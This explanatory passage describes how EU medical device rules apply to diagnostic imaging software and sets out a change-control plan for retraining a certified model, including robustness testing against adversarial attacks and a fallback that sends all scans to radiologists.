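The European Union regulates medical imaging software under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent notified body has to assess it before sale. The maker must manage risks, including information security risks, according to the state of the art, and a significant change to the software can require the notified body's approval. The Regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples, so the maker has to include them in its own risk analysis. The EU AI Act's robustness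 requirements are due to apply later.

Change control matters for certified models because retraining invalidates every certificate. A maker that expects hospitals to buy new scanners could list "retraining on images from a new scanner" in its plan, with these conditions for release:

- sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 90% on each supported scanner, with a stated number of positives;
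- certified sensitivity of at least 60% at the same radius and pixel scale as before;
- a new adaptive attack on the retrained model, with results no worse than the old model's;
- an abstention rate that the hospital's radiologists can handle.

The plan also needs to cover what happens when someone breaks the defence, since a fix may take a long time to reach hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues point out that as late as 2013, most US hospitals used a list of disease codes published in 1978. The maker should therefore include a setting that stops the model from clearing scans on its own and sends them all to radiologists until the update arrives.
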